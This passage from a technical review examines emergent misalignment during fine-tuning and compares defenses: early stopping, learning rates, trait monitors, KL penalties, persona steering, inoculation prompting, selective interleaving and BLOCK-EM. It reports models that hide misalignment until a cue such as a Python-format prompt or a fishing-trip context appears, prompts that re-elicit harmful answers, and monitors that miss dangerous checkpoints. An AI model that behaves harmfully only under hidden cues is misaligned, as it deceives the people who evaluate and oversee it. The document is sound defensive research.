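On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill by the last safe step, and in five of the seven runs they had learned at least 90%. They thus learned most of the skill before becoming misaligned, which early stopping requires. But in DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment began only a fifth of the way through the run, so a developer who trained for the usual full epoch would have trained past the last safe step.

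The safe period also differed between runs of the same model. For Qwen3-235B, step 24 was safe with one seed, but the other seed was safe only until step 12. A developer who relied on the first run and stopped at step 24 in the second could have ended up with a misaligned model. A fixed number of steps is therefore not a usable rule, even for one model and one dataset.

"Safe" here means only that a test with 720 completions per model found no difference at the 5% significance level, which does not show that the two versions are equal. The researchers also picked each checkpoint in hindsight, by searching backward from the end of the run. Because the control was itself fine-tuned on secure code, the comparison misses any harm that secure code also causes.

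Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness with questions built around common misconceptions, fell significantly in 13 runs. In 11 of them, an earlier checkpoint kept the original truthfulness and, on average, 99% of the skill. In the other two, truthfulness fell almost from the start, and the last checkpoints that preserved it had learned only 6% and 0% of the skill. Only five of the 15 runs with either problem had both, so a developer who monitored one could easily miss the other.

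The researchers then tried to bring misalignment back with system prompts that told the models to be malicious, evil or careless about security. Under these prompts, 43% to 48% of the early-stopped Qwen3-235B's answers were misaligned, close to the 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and well above the 21% to 27% for the control. Early stopping seems to have hidden much of the change in this model without preventing it. It worked better on DeepSeek-V3.1. When told to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the control and 74% for the fully trained version.

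### Harmful advice: no safe period

The same procedure failed on bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and on average the last safe checkpoint came after only 39% of the total drop in training loss. No model reached 90% while still safe, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint. These percentages measure loss, not skill, so they aren't strictly comparable with those for code. The researchers suggest that the training data were too close to what the benchmark measures, since giving patients reckless advice itself shows disregard for human safety.

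Zhang and colleagues found a similarly tight link between how well Qwen2.5-32B fitted risky financial advice and how harmful its answers to other questions became. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried weakened this link much. When one run had a lower training loss than another, it was never better aligned by more than about 2 points out of 100 on 320 questions about harmful behavior. For this kind of data, stopping early reduces the harm, but the model also learns less of the skill.

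Training length can matter even with an explicit penalty. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalized a small set of internal features linked to misalignment and cut emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned with much longer training.

### Benign data: the first epochs can be the worst

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, whose tests of Safe LoRA appear above, also tracked accuracy and safety over five epochs of ordinary LoRA training on benign data. Accuracy on the new task rose throughout for nearly every model and dataset. Harm rates usually rose in the first and second epochs and then fell. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, Qwen-4B was safer, and only Llama-1B was more harmful on average.

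A developer who cautiously stopped one of these runs after the first or second epoch could have ended up with a less accurate and less safe model. The team doesn't know why safety recovered. Single-word answers distorted the results for two of the datasets, but harm also declined over the epochs in Llama-8B on the other three, and on all four collections of harmful requests.

This seems to contradict the results for insecure code, where longer training made things worse. Timing explains part of the conflict. The insecure-code runs ended after one epoch, the point at which the benign runs were first measured after training began. Harm could rise during the first epoch in both cases, with only the benign runs continuing long enough to show a recovery. We have less reason to expect a recovery with insecure code, since every further epoch repeats the same flawed examples.

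The two studies also measured different behaviors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues sent harmful requests and checked whether the answers were unsafe, while the insecure-code study looked for harmful completions that nobody had asked for. Training can worsen one of these behaviors much more than the other. In the insecure-code study, GPT-4o still refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT after training on the same kind of data, compared with 99.0% before, but its alignment score fell from 91.8% to 77.0%. A developer who tested only refusal at each checkpoint would have seen almost nothing wrong.

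The baselines also differed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared each model with its original version, so their curves include whatever harm ordinary fine-tuning does. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used a secure-code control with similar training, so most of that harm would cancel out. An early loss of refusal like the one in the benign curves could have occurred in both the control and the model compared with it without affecting the result.

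Different judges may explain some of the recovery, since in Llama-1B the harm rate fell over the five epochs while compliance rose. Model size also differed, from at most 8 billion weights in the benign experiments to more than 200 billion in the two models that consistently became misaligned. Given these differences, the results don't contradict each other, but it isn't possible to say which difference matters most. Testing both behaviors throughout the same five-epoch runs, on benign and on insecure data, would help identify it.

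### What a lower learning rate adds

Some companies that offer fine-tuning return only the finished model, so customers can't go back to an earlier checkpoint. This was the case for GPT-4o in the insecure-code study, and the researchers lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default instead. The gap in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, a 76.5% reduction, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. The researchers tried only one reduced rate on one closed model, and they don't show whether a shorter run at the normal rate would have done as well.

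Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested whether a low learning rate is just a way of training less. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each on a set of assistant conversations, at a range of constant learning rates, and compared the models at equal training loss. Those trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal states had rotated further from those of the original model. The low-rate models had fitted the new data just as well, so they had not simply learned less.

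Shorter steps can achieve the same improvement in the loss with less rotation of the internal states. When Rofin and colleagues varied the length of a single step, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to it, but the improvement in the loss grew more slowly. Suppose, for example, that a step of length s rotates the states by s units and lowers the loss by s − s²/2. One step of length 1 lowers the loss by 0.5 and rotates the states by 1 unit. Steps of length 0.1 lower the loss by 0.095 each, so five or six of them achieve the same improvement with about half the rotation.

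Most of the extra rotation at high learning rates occurred near the start of training. Early stopping can't undo this rotation, but a low learning rate can limit it because it applies from the first step. However, the experiments measured general ability rather than refusal, and they used small models.

Larger models show the same pattern. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, taught Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. Compared with the settings that scored best on this task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points on a suite of earlier abilities. The smaller batches matter because they allow more steps in the same two epochs, which makes up for the shorter steps.

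Joshi and colleagues also reproduced a result from *Retaining by Doing*, in which SFT on general knowledge made Llama-3.1-8B forget severely while GRPO did not. They then found settings under which SFT matched GRPO's accuracy on the new task with essentially no forgetting. The advantage of on-policy training in that comparison may therefore depend heavily on the settings chosen for SFT.

Lowering the learning rate doesn't always preserve the gains from fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that under a standard schedule, a lower rate reduced forgetting but left accuracy on the new task uncompetitive. The paper bounds the forgetting from one step by the learning rate times the square root of the loss on that batch. Its proposed schedule keeps this product constant, so a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with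 a loss of 1. The learning rate therefore starts low, when the loss is high, and rises as the loss falls. Joshi and colleagues may have lost so little accuracy at low rates because they used smaller batches.

There is less evidence about refusal itself. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that, after training on selected benign examples, harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers suggest a lower rate as a simple mitigation. Joshi and colleagues' suite includes refusal of harmful prompts and resistance to jailbreaks, but these are only two of the nine categories in the average.

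That average is a poor safety test. One of Joshi and colleagues' rules for choosing settings is to add the gain on the new task to the change in the suite's average and pick the settings with the highest total. If refusal fell from 95% to 50% and nothing else changed, the average would drop by only 5 points, and a gain of 6 points on the new task would outweigh it. Their other rule is to pick the settings with the largest gain among those that keep forgetting below a set limit. This rule suits safety better, as long as refusal has its own limit.

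### Can monitoring choose the stopping point?

Testing behavior at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so a warning signal that takes less would be useful. Nghiem and colleagues built one from the seven traits they track in a model's internal states. Every 10 steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average internal state had moved along each trait's direction. A statistical model fitted to earlier training runs with known outcomes then predicted the share of misaligned answers. A prediction above 6% triggered an alarm.

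They tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from held-out datasets, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table compares it with signals that take less compute.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Distance moved by internal states | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Training loss | 47.0 | 15.9 |
| Length of the adapter's update | 50.2 | 16.7 |

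Training loss, which most developers already watch, missed nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints. The total length of the weight update did no better, although measuring each layer separately reduced the share missed to 17.1%. A developer therefore can't choose a safe stopping point just by limiting how far the weights move.

The trait monitor mostly detects misalignment as it happens. Of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the model crossed the 6% threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in 4. A developer would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint, which is possible only if the software has saved one. The alarm would be a reason to run full behavioral tests on nearby checkpoints.

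The monitor's accuracy also depends on the runs used to calibrate it. When applied unchanged to full fine-tuning, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints, partly because the internal states settle much sooner there than with LoRA. On a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, it missed all of them, and still missed 16.4% after recalibration on that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned before training, even after recalibration. Rao and colleagues found no reliable sign of misalignment in either the adapter's weights or the size of the gradients.

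### What to measure at each checkpoint

To apply early stopping as a safety rule, a developer has to measure the wanted skill and each unwanted change separately. The skill needs a test on new examples, because training loss can keep falling after the model has learned it. The safety tests should cover answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless ones, unprompted misalignment and truthfulness. A coherence check, such as perplexity, guards against the judging errors described earlier. The developer should compare the results with the reference model's. A control trained on harmless data can show what caused a change, but not that it is acceptable.

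The tests also have to be large enough. In Zhang and colleagues' search for better schedules, the largest advantage fell from about 16 points on 24 of the harmful-behavior questions to about 2 points on all 320. Most of the apparent advantage was noise. A developer choosing among many checkpoints with a small test would often pick one that scored well by chance. Joshi and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing settings on one set of questions and reporting results on another, except for tool use, where they had too few questions to divide.

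Accepting any checkpoint without a significant difference is also flawed because a smaller test lets more checkpoints pass. It is better to set a maximum harm rate and require the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below it. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests, its true rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. With no unsafe answers to 1,840 requests, the number Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, the upper limit falls to 0.16%.

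The right time to measure depends on the data. DeepSeek-V3.1's safe period ended after 8 steps, so checkpoints at the end of each epoch would have missed it. The benign runs recovered only after the second epoch, so stopping at the first sign of harm would have ruled out the better models that came later. It is safer to save checkpoints often from the start, finish the planned run and then choose the one with the best task score among those that pass every safety limit. If no checkpoint passes those limits and has learned enough of the skill, as happened with bad medical advice, the developer has to change the data or the training method.

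## Explicit penalties tested against emergent misalignment

When early stopping fails, as it did with bad medical advice, a developer can change the training objective or the data. Kaczér and colleagues compared both options. All their SFT runs used LoRA, so the results also show how much misalignment an adapter fails to prevent on its own.

### Five defenses added to LoRA

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: the insecure code from Betley and colleagues, and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples, one epoch and a rank-32 adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices. They tested five defenses:

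- A KL penalty with λ = 0.1, computed on the fine-tuning data.
- LDIFS, a penalty on the squared distance between the two models' internal states at every fifth layer.
- Persona steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the internal states during training and removes it afterward. Since the direction is already present, training has less reason to build it into the weights.
- Inoculation prompting, which trains the model under a system prompt calling it evil and malicious, then omits that prompt in use.
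- Interleaving, which mixes ordinary instruction examples into the training data, here 5% extra.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. In each pair, the first figure is broad misalignment, the percentage of answers to 24 general questions that a judging model rated misaligned but coherent. The second is the percentage of answers to new questions on the training subject that were harmful. A high second figure counts as success because it shows that the model still learned the behavior in the customer's data despite the defense.

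| Defense | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Incoherent general answers, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 | 17.8 |
| Persona steering | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 | 4.1 |
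| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 / 53.2 | 16.5 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 52.5 | 17.9 / 14.7 | 14.0 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 | 18.5 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 | 13.4 |

The first row shows the broad misalignment that the adapter alone failed to prevent. It was worse in the larger model, at 35% to 41% for the three kinds of advice. Without full fine-tuning runs for comparison, we can't tell whether the adapter reduced broad misalignment at all. Experiments by Drake and Eberstadt and by Nghiem and colleagues gave conflicting results on whether a lower rank would have helped.

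LDIFS changed almost nothing, even when Kaczér and colleagues raised its coefficient a hundredfold. It didn't reduce narrow learning either, so the penalty was probably too weak to affect training at any strength they tried. These results are therefore weak evidence about what a much stronger version would do.

Persona steering reduced broad misalignment the most on average, by 96.6%. It steers toward the persona, the opposite of the intervention that backfired for Drake and Eberstadt, so both results fit the idea that training compensates for the steering. But steering also blocked most of the narrow learning on legal and security advice, and it failed in reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on GSM8K reached 90.7% accuracy without steering but only 38.3% with it, below the 66.3% it scored before training. Steering may have done much more damage in reinforcement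 learning because the model has to learn from answers it produces while steered.

### The price of a KL penalty

The KL penalty cut broad misalignment by more than 90% on every dataset and nearly eliminated incoherent answers. It also removed between 31% and 62% of the narrow learning. A weaker penalty doesn't always offer a way out, as the results for different values of λ show (broad misalignment first, then narrow, in percent):

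| λ | Code | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 / 51.6 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 25.3 / 22.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 / 52.5 | 15.4 / 53.4 | 23.5 / 22.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 / 50.2 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 18.4 / 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 3.0 / 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 7.5 | 0.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.6 |

For insecure code, λ = 0.03 removed most of the spread with almost no drawback, but no value in the table achieved this for legal advice. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two tables give 2.2% and 3.0% for the same setting on legal data, so small differences mean little.

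Preventing a model from learning harmless tasks is more worrying than preventing customers from training it to give bad legal advice, which a provider may not mind. To measure this effect, Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, an arithmetic task in which the operators change meaning. In one version, addition and multiplication trade places, so 4 + 2 equals 8. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 30% to 38% on the three versions with altered operators. With the KL penalty, it scored at most 1%, no better than before training, while all the other defenses let it learn. The penalty did no harm on the version with normal operators.

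A short calculation shows how a modest penalty can have this effect. Suppose the reference model gives the required token a probability of one in a million because the token contradicts normal arithmetic. With a reverse KL penalty and λ = 0.1, the total loss is lowest when the fine-tuned model gives that token a probability of about 0.69. If an answer contains ten such tokens, the model has about a 2% chance of producing all of them. At λ = 1, the probability that minimizes the loss for a single token is about 0.09.

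An unfamiliar task doesn't necessarily run into this problem. Before training, the same model scored 0% on an exact-match test of questions about Faroese texts. After training, it scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. Learning Faroese requires new knowledge, but the model may not have to reverse something it was nearly certain about. In the GRPO experiment, a coefficient of 0.1 lowered accuracy by only three points, roughly consistent with the penalty's small effect in Rottman and colleagues' adapter runs. A coefficient of 1 left accuracy at 61.3%, below the untrained model's.

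*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models that pick up unwanted traits from another model's answers. In an experiment with malicious responses, raising the KL coefficient from 0.5 to 5 reduced misaligned answers from 26.3% to 3.6%, but the loss in task performance grew from 0.7 to 12.3 points. Penalizing drift along just one trait direction reduced misaligned answers to 6.5% with no measurable loss in task performance. The KL penalty hurts performance because it penalizes every change in the outputs, including the ones the developer wants.

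### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without changing in any other way. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why this rarely happens in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, general misalignment takes a smaller weight update than narrow misalignment and is more stable. Soligo and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep the misalignment narrow, but it spread again after a little more training without the penalty.

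A hypothetical example with two perpendicular directions in weight space shows why update size matters. Moving one unit along the general direction raises the log-odds of bad medical advice by 2 and also makes the model harmful on other subjects. Moving one unit along the narrow direction raises the log-odds by 1 and affects nothing else. If the data require an increase of 5, using only the narrow direction takes an update of length 5, while using only the general direction takes 2.5. Gradient descent combines them, moving 2 units along the general direction and 1 along the narrow one. This update has length 2.24, and four fifths of the increase comes from the harmful general direction.

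This is a serious problem for constraints that work by keeping updates small. Capping the update's length at 3 would permit the general solution but rule out the purely narrow one. Stopping early would shrink both parts of the update by the same proportion. A penalty on behavior on other subjects can favor the narrow direction, but only while it is active. The general direction is still steeper, so if the penalty is removed and the loss can still fall, training starts moving along that direction again.

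Zhang and colleagues looked for a schedule that keeps training narrow and failed to find one, which fits this account. Drake and Eberstadt's results on insecure code fit it less well, because full fine-tuning stayed narrow where low-rank training did not. The data and the directions available to the update must therefore also affect which solution is easier.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, question how general the "general" solution is. Before any harmful training, they measured the distance between 822 test prompts and the training data in the model's internal states. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped the prompts and reported the best layer for each model, both of which tend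 to strengthen a correlation. But they also lowered misalignment by an average of 52.5% by changing only the format of the training data, presenting the same content as code instead of advice.

Their results give reason to doubt defenses built around one harmful direction. In an Olmo model, the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. The results also suggest that KL divergence is better measured on prompts that resemble the training data but ask about something else. Kaczér and colleagues computed it only on the training data, where the penalty interferes most directly with learning the narrow skill.

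### Adding examples the harmful persona predicts badly

Interleaving instead adds training examples on other subjects, with their own correct answers, so a change that makes the model harmful everywhere lowers the loss on the bad advice but raises it on the added examples. The objective doesn't penalize the narrow skill itself, which may explain why interleaving preserved it on all four datasets.

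Most ordinary examples provide little of this pressure, because a misaligned model can predict them almost as well as an aligned one. Kaczér and colleagues therefore scored each candidate by the gap in loss between the two:

score = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / (loss of aligned model + ε),

where ε is a small constant that stops very easy examples from dominating. Since perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, they call this a perplexity gap. An example with a loss of 0.5 in the aligned model and 0.8 in the misaligned ones scores about 0.6, while one with losses of 2.0 and 2.3 scores only 0.15. To imitate a provider facing new data, they used misaligned models trained on datasets other than the one under test.

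Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which made the fine-tuned models less coherent on general questions. The version in the last row of the first table therefore excludes answers with refusal words near the start. It cut broad misalignment by an average of 94.3% and left narrow learning intact, and in separate tests it didn't impede learning of OpSwap or Faroese. These results made it the best method overall, although persona steering and the KL penalty produced fewer incoherent answers. The tests didn't measure whether the selected examples also help the models keep refusing harmful requests.

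The benefit of selection was less clear in the 32-billion-weight model. With 5% extra data, selected examples left broad misalignment at 4.0% on legal advice, 7.9% on medical advice and 5.7% on security advice, compared with 3.2%, 11.3% and 5.3% for random examples. Answers generated by the original model to randomly chosen prompts did about as well as random examples, and they kept incoherence between 1% and 4%, compared with 7% to 11% for selected examples. Adding 50% selected examples instead of 5% brought misalignment below 0.5% but took correspondingly more training compute.

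### Misalignment that returns with a cue

A model can appear aligned on general questions but be misaligned in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, at most 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they added a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, as in the code data, the rate rose to 25.0% for the 90% mixture and 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code.

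Another experiment used a mix of normal recipes and fish recipes that contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the trained model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Mixing in benign data had apparently taught the model when to be harmful, as well as making it harmful less often.

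Kaczér and colleagues report an average over 24 questions, which could miss harm that appears only on prompts resembling the training data. Their selected examples may prevent such harm better than the ordinary conversations in the GPT-4o experiment, but they would need to test this on prompts with cues from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues still consider mixing useful because it often lowers misalignment even when the cue is present.

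Inoculation prompting has the same weakness, and the prompt used in training can itself trigger misaligned answers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with rank-32 adapters on five harmful datasets, including the legal and security advice above. The 7-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt, and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt that called it a malicious assistant. Such an explicit prompt could draw some harmful answers from any model, but milder prompts about risky advice or unusual tips also raised the rate.

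The best predictor of a prompt's effect was how closely it reproduced the internal state from inoculated training. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the smaller model, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. A developer who searches only for prompts with similar wording could therefore miss some triggers.

### Penalizing selected features or tokens

A more selective penalty can interfere less with the intended task. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's BLOCK-EM acts on 20 internal features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. They found these features by comparing the original model with a deliberately misaligned one and checking that changing each feature could cause or reduce misalignment. During training, the penalty applies only when a feature moves in the harmful direction past its value in the reference model.

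With a rank-16 adapter and no penalty, training on bad financial advice made 40% of general answers misaligned. A moderate penalty halved that rate, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers above layer 20 improved the trade-off. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with little change in incoherence, and the model still learned the narrow task. Across six subjects, BLOCK-EM also preserved more of the task than the KL penalty did for the same reduction in misalignment.

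Freezing the upper layers did not stop misalignment from returning with longer training. Restoring the original state at layer 20 while the model generated its answer removed the misalignment again, so the harmful signal had reached that layer through features the penalty didn't cover. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues froze the layers linked to refusal, the damage moved elsewhere.

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, combine LoRA with a simpler penalty aimed at refusal. They choose words common in refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", and look up their logits, the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. At every position t in the training text, the penalty adds

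λ · Σ (reference logit − current logit)²,

summed over the chosen tokens. After Alpaca training at rank 16, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-2-7B was 2.9% with a penalty on "I", compared with 23.7% for LoRA alone and 3.5% for SaLoRA. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rate was zero, compared with 62.3% for LoRA. Each step took about a third longer. On Alpaca, the loss on held-out examples rose only from 0.79 to 0.80.

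Holding the logits of refusal words in place doesn't guarantee a refusal. If "cannot" has a logit of 5 and "Sure" has a logit of 0, and these are the only options, the model chooses "cannot" 99.3% of the time. Raising "Sure" to 10 reduces that to 0.7% and incurs no penalty, because the logit for "cannot" hasn't changed. In practice the penalty worked much better than this example suggests, and so did penalties on randomly chosen tokens. The benefit may come from restricting the final internal state in general, rather than from restricting refusal words in particular.

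Bach and Tran also used larger values of λ for data they knew to be high-risk, but a provider may not know in advance whether data is high-risk. They tested harmful requests, not emergent misalignment, so their method can't yet be compared directly with the defenses above.

### What each method requires

The methods differ in what a developer must have or know before training. "Reference" means running the reference model during training.

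| Method | Reference | Chosen inputs | Known layers, directions or tokens | Saved checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with a rank cap | No | None | Which matrices to adapt | No |
| Safe LoRA | No, but needs base and aligned weights | None | None | No |
| SaLoRA, GuardSpace | Beforehand only | Harmful prompts | Found from those prompts | No |
| Freezing refusal layers | No | Prompts to locate the layers | Layers | No |
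| Early stopping | No | Tests of each behavior | None | Yes |
| KL penalty | Yes | Training data by default | None | No |
| LDIFS | Yes | Training data | Layers to compare | No |
| Safety-token penalty | Yes | Training data | Tokens | No |
| BLOCK-EM | Yes | Prompts that reveal misalignment | One layer and its harmful features | A misaligned model |
| Persona steering | Beforehand only | Contrasting prompts | One layer and a direction | No |
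| Inoculation prompting | No | A description of the unwanted behavior | None | No |
| Selected interleaving | Beforehand only | Benign examples | None | Misaligned models |

Developers can use LoRA, Safe LoRA and the KL penalty without specifying what might go wrong, but to choose the rank, the threshold or λ, they must still test the behavior they want to keep. For interleaving and inoculation, those tests should include prompts that imitate the format and subject of the training data, because Dubiński and colleagues found the remaining harm on such prompts.
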